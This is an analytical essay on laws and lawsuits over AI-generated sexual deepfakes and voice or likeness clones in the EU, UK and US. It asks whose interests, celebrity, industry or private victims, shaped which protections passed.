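The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, added the European ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The ban covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A company may not supply a system intended for this. It also may not supply a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. Those could include training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting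 abusive accounts.

Suppliers must also correct misuse that they see or that people report. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Fortune (2026) that Elon Musk made light of the abuse on Grok for almost two weeks instead of fixing it. Under the new rule, a delay like that could break the law even if the original filters had been adequate.

The ban does not cover pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden, so an app could still put a woman in a bikini without her consent. Its restriction on using a system applies only to "deployers", which under the AI Act excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate therefore does not break the AI Act, though he may break national criminal law.

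Large companies face the highest maximum fines. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum is normally the higher of the two sums, but the lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, while a developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million. Regulators can also order a tool off the market, which should worry the small company more.

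Victims do not have to sue, because people and organisations can either complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's AI Office alone handles some cases, including those involving systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and those involving systems inside very large platforms, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Grok on X should therefore fall to the AI Office, not to 27 national regulators.

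English law relies on criminal punishment. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant did so. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without consent. Managers who agreed to the offence, or knowingly let it happen, can also go to prison. Because the English definition of an intimate image includes people in underwear, the offence covers some tools that the EU ban misses.

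The same Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a notice and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

In the United States, Minnesota officials can fine companies that enable nude fakes of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state enacted the ban on 7 May, and xAI challenged it on 27 July, five days before it took effect. In September the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it during the case. He reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted more quickly, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Gizmodo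 quotes him calling those issues "complex" and promising to consider them when he rules on the state's request to dismiss the case.

Under California's 2025 amendments, a company that hosts a nudification service or processes its payments can become liable if it continues for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used older consumer protection law to sue the operators of 16 nudification sites, so no victim had to bring the case. The sites had together received over 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

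Ding and colleagues point out that several other states criminalise creating fake intimate images without defining who the creator is. The creator could be the user who types the request, the company that runs the app, or the developer of the model inside it.

### The lawsuits over Grok

Private lawsuits are testing whether older American law already imposes a duty on the makers of general-purpose tools. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* recounts that Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. The Verge reports that she called Grok a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed". xAI sued her in Texas the same day.

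St. Clair's lawyers chose these theories largely to get past Section 230. She argues that it does not apply because Grok generated the pictures, making them xAI's own creation. xAI could reply that users supplied the photographs and the instructions. The design claim avoids that dispute because it concerns the product rather than what anyone posted. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was driving.

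People without a public profile have sued too. A class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that xAI failed to put safeguards in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The anonymous plaintiff feared that her employer or co-workers would see the fake, according to Tech Policy Press. More than a hundred people viewed it over three days, and the complaint alleges that X refused to remove it. In March three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into sexual abuse material. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) describes the teenagers' case as a possible test of Section 230.

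The known rulings concern where the cases will continue and whether the women must reveal their names. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of a case, apparently St. Clair's, to Texas. xAI also wants to move the California class action to Texas, and KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the four plaintiffs are resisting. Location matters because the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Snap binds judges in California but not in Texas, where O'Connor has already held that Section 230 protects X against a claim over real intimate images.

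So far, fame has not given St. Clair an obvious legal advantage. She asked for an order to stop xAI from making further deepfakes of her, which the company could obey by blocking only her face. The unknown women's class action may help more people, because if it succeeds it could compensate many victims who never hired a lawyer and pressure xAI to change how Grok handles everyone's images.

### Blocking names and blocking photographs

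Developers' own safeguards also differ in whether they protect particular people or everyone. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, released in 2023, refused requests that named a public figure. In March 2025, OpenAI added a newer generator to ChatGPT and allowed pictures of adult public figures, but let them opt out.

A filter on names does little for private individuals, who also need it less. A generator can draw a film star from her name because it was trained on thousands of pictures of her, but it usually cannot draw a dental nurse until somebody uploads her photograph. The safeguard that matters to private individuals is therefore a limit on what users can do with photographs of real people.

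The version of OpenAI's video app Sora released in September 2025 was supposed to block videos of any living person, famous or not, who had not recorded their own likeness and given permission. But early users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent. He took the problem to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and in October OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in a joint statement with him, the union and major talent agencies. The company also stopped videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, and let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same.

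This case partly supports both sides of the argument about fame. The original rule protected everyone, and a better filter for unauthorised likenesses could help people who never complained. But OpenAI strengthened the filter after a star, a union and several agencies objected together. A private individual who found the same fault would have been able only to submit a reporting form.

Voice-cloning services can check whether the person in a recording has agreed to be cloned. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, four required little more than a ticked box confirming the user's right to clone the voice. The other two made users record a consent statement or supply fresh audio. Those checks protect ordinary people as well as famous ones, because the service does not need to recognise the speaker.

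A rule that covers everyone can still fail in practice. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation that found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

### Open models, lawful pictures and foreign apps

The main practical objection to these duties is that the same software has legitimate uses. An image editor that can undress a woman in a photo can also show a shopper how a swimsuit would fit. Suppose people ask a general-purpose editor for a million changes a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others stops 950 fakes but refuses 9,990 lawful edits. That may still be worthwhile, since a shopper can rephrase her request while a victim cannot undo a fake. The EU rule is meant to limit the burden on lawful uses by requiring adequate safeguards, not perfect ones,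 and by leaving developers free to build the underlying capability.

Open models are harder to control, because anyone can download one, remove its filters and run it privately. Ding and colleagues note that people have adapted models such as Stable Diffusion into tens of thousands of variants for making sexual fakes. Researchers have also found that some models can produce abuse material even after their training data has been filtered. Under the EU law, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model, and the test for general-purpose systems excludes results that need significant technical modification.

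A ban can still help if it removes the easy tools. Someone on a specialist forum may know how to adapt an open model, but the typical schoolboy wants an app that works in minutes. Making fakes harder to produce should protect students more than film stars, because fakes of film stars often come from skilled hobbyists. The benefit would shrink if schoolboys asked those hobbyists to make the fakes for them.

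Free speech is a more serious problem in the United States, where a court could strike down a ban that covers too many lawful pictures. The European ban does not cover invented people, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or anyone who has explicitly consented. But it has no exception for satire, so a broadcaster would need a president's permission to make a realistic AI nude of him. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. That criticism of the process is fair, though waiting for a review would have left the tools on sale for longer.

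Foreign operators may ignore all of these laws. ClothOff's alleged developers live in Belarus, where European fines and English prison sentences are unlikely to deter them. Governments can put more pressure on the companies through which users find and pay for such tools. On the day the EU ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. English law protects a hosting company that unknowingly stores such a tool, but only if it removes the tool promptly after learning of it. These measures cannot stop someone who already has the address of a foreign website, but they make a fifteen-year-old less likely to come across one in an advertisement.

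## Who gets these laws passed

If synthetic media laws protect famous people better, one reason may be that famous people help pass laws that suit them, through their own publicity or through the companies and unions that represent them. Three American measures allow a rough test of this, because different people promoted each one.

### Three bills in Congress

The public campaign for the TAKE IT DOWN Act focused on private victims. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced the bill with Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. When he asked the Senate to pass it that September, he began with a schoolgirl whose classmate had made and shared a fake nude of her, and whose parents had complained to the platform without success, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024). One of the bill's main advocates was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. Snapchat had removed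 fake nudes of her only after about nine months and a call from Cruz's office.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, too late for the House to act. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and First Lady Melania Trump began campaigning for it that March. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April.

The DEFIANCE Act has more famous supporters. Senators introduced it in January 2024, within days of sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spreading online. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House effort, has described seeing a sexual deepfake of herself. Paris Hilton campaigned for the bill at the Capitol in January 2026 and again on 17 November. She said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

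The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act twice without opposition, but the House has never voted on it. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a Politico report in which four people working on the bill blamed the delay on Republican leaders not wanting to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. DeFrank (2026) reports in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* that she has given much the same explanation. Supporters of a stalled bill have a reason to blame its opponents' motives, but the bill's lead Republican in the House, Laurel Lee, also voiced "growing concern" about the delay. Semblen, which tracks members' public statements, lists nobody as opposing the current bill, though most members have said nothing that it could classify as support or opposition.

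The NO FAKES Act has the strongest industry support. Its backers come from Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). The 2026 bill is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He blocked it again on 17 November.

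| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known supporters | Teenage victims, Melania Trump | Paris Hilton, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Record companies, studios, performers' unions |
| First public version | June 2024 | January 2024 | October 2023 |
| Senator who blocked it | Cory Booker, September 2024 | Cynthia Lummis, June 2024 | Ted Cruz, September and November 2026 |
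| Progress in the Senate | Passed December 2024 and February 2025 | Passed July 2024 and January 2026 | Left committee June 2026 |
| Progress in the House | Passed April 2025 | No vote | No vote |

One senator could stop each bill because its supporters had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a long debate but fails if any senator objects. An objection also blocked Cruz's own bill in 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*. Two of the three bills later passed the Senate, so an objection of this kind is a poor measure of a bill's support.

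The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill with the least famous victims, became law, while the NO FAKES bill, which has the richest supporters, has not passed either chamber. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest version of the claim that fame and money decide which laws pass. The bills also differ in other ways. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a narrow kind of image and had the first lady's support, while the NO FAKES bill would create a new property right. Party rivalry probably explains the DEFIANCE Act's delay better than anything about its victims.

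### Who was in the room

Supporters want to pass a bill and also to influence its contents, and hearings give some idea of who had the chance to do so.

In April 2024 a Senate subcommittee on intellectual property heard six witnesses on a draft of the NO FAKES Act: the head of Warner Music, the singer FKA twigs, a leader of SAG-AFTRA, a lawyer for the film studios' trade association, the head of a group representing music streaming services, and a law professor. The witnesses at a second hearing, in May 2025, were the country singer Martina McBride, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), a YouTube executive, and representatives of Consumer Reports and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The last two organizations could speak for ordinary people, but no private individual testified at either hearing about a fake of herself. Berry and her mother did testify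 at the hearing Cruz held in Texas in June 2024 on the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Lobbying disclosures are less informative. American organisations that employ lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill or which clauses they wanted. Private citizens who lobby for themselves, such as a mother who visits her senator, report nothing. The disclosures can therefore show that an industry lobbied on a bill, but not which wording it obtained.

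The text of the NO FAKES bill gives better clues. The bill would let record companies sue over clones of their artists, give film-makers an exception for biographical dramas, and give platforms immunity if they remove material after a valid notice. It would also let actors' unions negotiate their own licensing terms. *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act* (Patience, 2026) describes a letter in which the National Association of Broadcasters, whose members would benefit from the exception for news, urged Congress to pass the bill. It is a fairly safe inference that these provisions reflect what each group asked for.

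However, the bill does not serve only the industries. Its ban on selling one's replica rights outright protects performers from record companies and studios. The 2026 revision also answered Rothman's objection to letting managers sign replica licences for living adults. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists the anti-sexual violence organisation RAINN and the American Medical Association among the supporters, along with Getty Images and the musicians' union. Doctors also need the bill, because scammers use fakes of them to sell pills.

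### Industry, celebrity and sympathy

Industry lobbying, celebrity attention and sympathy for private victims could each explain how these laws came about. They predict different kinds of law.

Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule is worth a combined $30 million a year to three companies and $1 a year to each of 100 million people. The public has more than three times as much to gain in total, but nobody would lobby for $1. If industries drive these laws, we would expect the laws to create rights that companies can license, inherit or enforce, with exceptions for other well-organised industries. The NO FAKES bill fits this prediction well. So do California's two 2024 replica laws, which cover performers' contracts and dead celebrities. SAG-AFTRA sponsored both, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them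 at the union's headquarters.

Celebrity attention should lead to laws soon after a famous person's case makes the news, but those laws need not favour famous people. The DEFIANCE Act fits this pattern, since senators introduced it after the Taylor Swift fakes and it would protect ordinary victims on the same terms as famous ones. Tennessee's ELVIS Act fits partly. The governor signed it in a Nashville music bar with country stars beside him, and it protects everyone but gives record companies an extra power to sue.

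If legislators respond mainly to sympathetic private victims, their laws should focus on sexual images and children, and rely on criminal penalties and free removal, which help people who cannot pay for a lawsuit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, New Jersey's deepfake law, the changes South Korea made after the Telegram scandal and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools all fit this description. A group of women began the campaign for the Minnesota ban after discovering that a man they all knew had made sexual fakes of more than 80 women.

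When laws depend on sympathy for victims, people who attract less sympathy get less protection. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's condition about earlier exposure and the DEFIANCE Act's exclusion for commercial pornography both weaken protection for sex workers. The fake racist recording of the teacher would harm her as badly as a fake nude, but her case is harder to explain briefly on the Senate floor because listeners must first accept that the recording is fake. This is probably one reason the law protects victims of sexual fakes better than victims of other fakes, although free speech concerns are another.

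The explanations can also work together. Berry needed a senator's help before Snapchat would act, and her bill gained a good deal from the support of a First Lady who has been famous for decades. A private victim can make legislators care about a problem while a celebrity gets journalists to report on it. No single explanation accounts well for all the laws. Industry lobbying cannot easily explain why Congress gave student victims a removal procedure before it gave Warner Music one for cloned voices, and sympathy for students cannot explain why an actor's heirs might control his replica for seventy years.

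### Laws for candidates

Politicians write the laws but have not made themselves the best protected group. More than half of American states have passed laws on deceptive fakes of election candidates, but most of these laws apply only for a set period before an election, and many allow the fake if it is labeled. They have no fame threshold, so they protect a candidate for town council as much as a candidate for governor.

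California's experience suggests that laws against election deepfakes are easier to pass than to defend in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice, and Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. One allowed candidates, among others, to sue over deceptive election fakes, and the other required large platforms to remove or label them. Kohls sued, and in August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck down both. He found that the law allowing lawsuits violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 blocked the law on platforms.

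Political speech receives the strongest protection in American law, and a fake of a candidate during a campaign is nearly always about politics. A legislature can respond with a narrower law, such as one limited to false statements about when and where to vote, but that protects voters more than it protects the candidate. Members of Congress have better protection against sexual fakes, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal requirement covers them like anyone else.

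The self-interest theory has some merit. Ocasio-Cortez and Klobuchar have both sponsored bills on a kind of abuse they experienced themselves, and legislators who have seen fakes of colleagues need less persuading that the problem is real. That may have helped private victims too, but vote counts don't show how much of a legislator's support came from fear for herself and how much from concern for her constituents.

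### Who objects, and to what

EFF objects to the NO FAKES bill chiefly because it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. It signed a letter asking the Senate committee not to advance the bill in its current form (Mullin, *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, 2026). In another EFF article, *Tell Congress* (2026), Trendacosta argues that the bill adds a layer of censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of replicas. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also opposes the bill. FIRE has long argued that existing laws on fraud, defamation and publicity rights already cover many harmful fakes, so new laws mainly add risk for people who make lawful fakes.

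FIRE's argument is stronger for famous people than for private individuals. Tom Hanks had a good claim under existing law over his fake advertisement. A teacher whose pupil clones her voice may have no claim if people share the recording believing it is real, or if everyone knows it is fake.

The bill's sponsors reply that it protects speech. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the counter-notice procedure and exclusions for protected speech. The RIAA adds that the bill matches a recommendation to Congress, apparently from the White House's March 2026 AI framework, which called for clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. These replies answer part of the objection, because the protections would help a broadcaster with a legal department, but a teenager who posts a parody of a senator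 will probably not pay a notary to defend it.

Senators repeated some of these concerns even as they voted for the bill. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies, reports that Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns when the committee approved it, and that Alex Padilla raised the burden it would place on platforms. Cruz's position is a little awkward, because his own TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the person who posted a picture no right of reply and has no penalty for false requests. He could fairly answer that many replicas of politicians are political commentary, while few sexual images of real people are.

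Much less of this criticism applies to the DEFIANCE Act, which targets the people who make and share fakes and does not require platforms to remove anything. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supports the bill because it does not threaten online speech, and says in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the only remaining obstacle is a House vote. The Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed the 2024 version, and OpenAI supports the current one, as Semblen records. The TAKE IT DOWN Act still became law first, so free speech objections did not decide which of these bills passed.

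### Which state laws Congress would spare

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. The exceptions that politicians negotiated show fairly directly which groups they thought they could not ignore.

In June 2025 Cruz was trying to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. He insisted that his text did not affect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, according to Privacy Daily (2025), but Blackburn, who represents the state, was not satisfied. The two then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices. Blackburn said the change would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", Axios (2025) reported.

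Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the exceptions seemingly failed to protect the laws their drafters had in mind. The exceptions covered "generally applicable" laws, a term that doesn't easily fit a statute written about AI replicas. A state law also could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that technology companies would use those words against almost any law. A singer's record company could more easily afford to fight that argument in court than a student could.

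Blackburn abandoned the compromise. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*). Thom Tillis, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, was the only senator who voted to keep it. An attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would spare or offer |
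|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for five years | Child safety; names, images and voices; general laws, if not too burdensome |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Many AI laws | Child safety, consumer protection, fraud, general laws |
| Blackburn's draft, 2026 | Rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI; most replica laws | General laws, including judge-made law |
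| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Federal rules for developers of the most advanced models |
| Blackburn and White House talks, June 2026 | Some AI laws | NO FAKES Act, children's online safety bill, age checks |

The law firm Steptoe describes the White House's exceptions, and the National Law Review describes the scope of Blackburn's draft. Her draft would override "largely" all state laws on replicas but offer a federal right in exchange. By June 2026, she was negotiating a broader bargain in which the White House would support the NO FAKES Act and children's safety measures in return for overriding some state AI laws. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket" preemption (*Scoop*, 2026). The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, opposed the bargain, arguing that it would reduce Americans'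 freedom to speak online.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contained no similar bargain for performers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office shows that the draft's opening part concerns catastrophic risks and the companies that build frontier models. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the draft would override laws on how companies develop AI, including measures on models trained on child abuse material, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

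That draft probably wouldn't affect ordinary intimate image laws, because they punish people who share pictures. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is less certain to survive. The state could defend it as a rule about the services a company offers, while xAI could call it a rule about how a company builds a model. Private individuals have more to lose from that dispute than film stars do, because rules on tools protect people who never discover the fake.

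These exceptions repeatedly mention children and performers. They do not always explicitly mention adults depicted in sexual fakes, though general criminal laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act would still protect those adults. In an analysis of the original moratorium, the Senate Commerce Committee warned that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing civil remedies for AI-generated sexual material and laws on fakes in political advertisements, but said only that it would "possibly" affect laws protecting artists against replicas.

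### Harms that have no famous victim

People harmed by AI in other ways were mostly missing from the bargains. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the 2025 compromise would weaken state protection against AI discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment. A woman whose job application is unfairly rejected by a program is in some ways worse off than the victim of a fake nude. She usually can't see what happened to her, so she has no image to show lawmakers and may not know that others were treated the same way.

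Most of the proposals would spare general laws, so she could still rely on ordinary discrimination law, which applies whether a person or a program rejects her. But she could lose newer rules that require companies to tell her about the program or test it for bias, and without them she may never find out that she has a case. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination included rules of this kind, but it did not let her sue under it, and legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Illinois's human rights law has expressly covered AI discrimination in employment since January 2026, and job applicants can bring claims under it.

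Illinois also offers the best evidence that people can win strong rights without an industry behind them. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. If a company violates someone's rights under the law, that person can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without proving a loss. The law passed without a celebrity campaign, and the amount people can claim does not depend on the commercial value of their faces. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a claim over its photo-tagging software, and more than a million users shared the money. But the biometric laws in Texas and Washington leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

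These cases suggest a pattern for later AI rules, though they cannot prove it. Groups with something to license are likely to get rights they can sell and enforce. Victims whose injury is visible and easy to condemn are likely to get criminal penalties against offenders and free removal of the material. People whom AI harms in small, unseen ways will more often depend on a regulator. If this is right, film actors should get rules on AI training before call centre workers whose recorded calls train their replacements, even if the workers lose more. A law that gave those workers consent rights and fixed damages, without a union or famous supporter behind it, would be evidence against this prediction.
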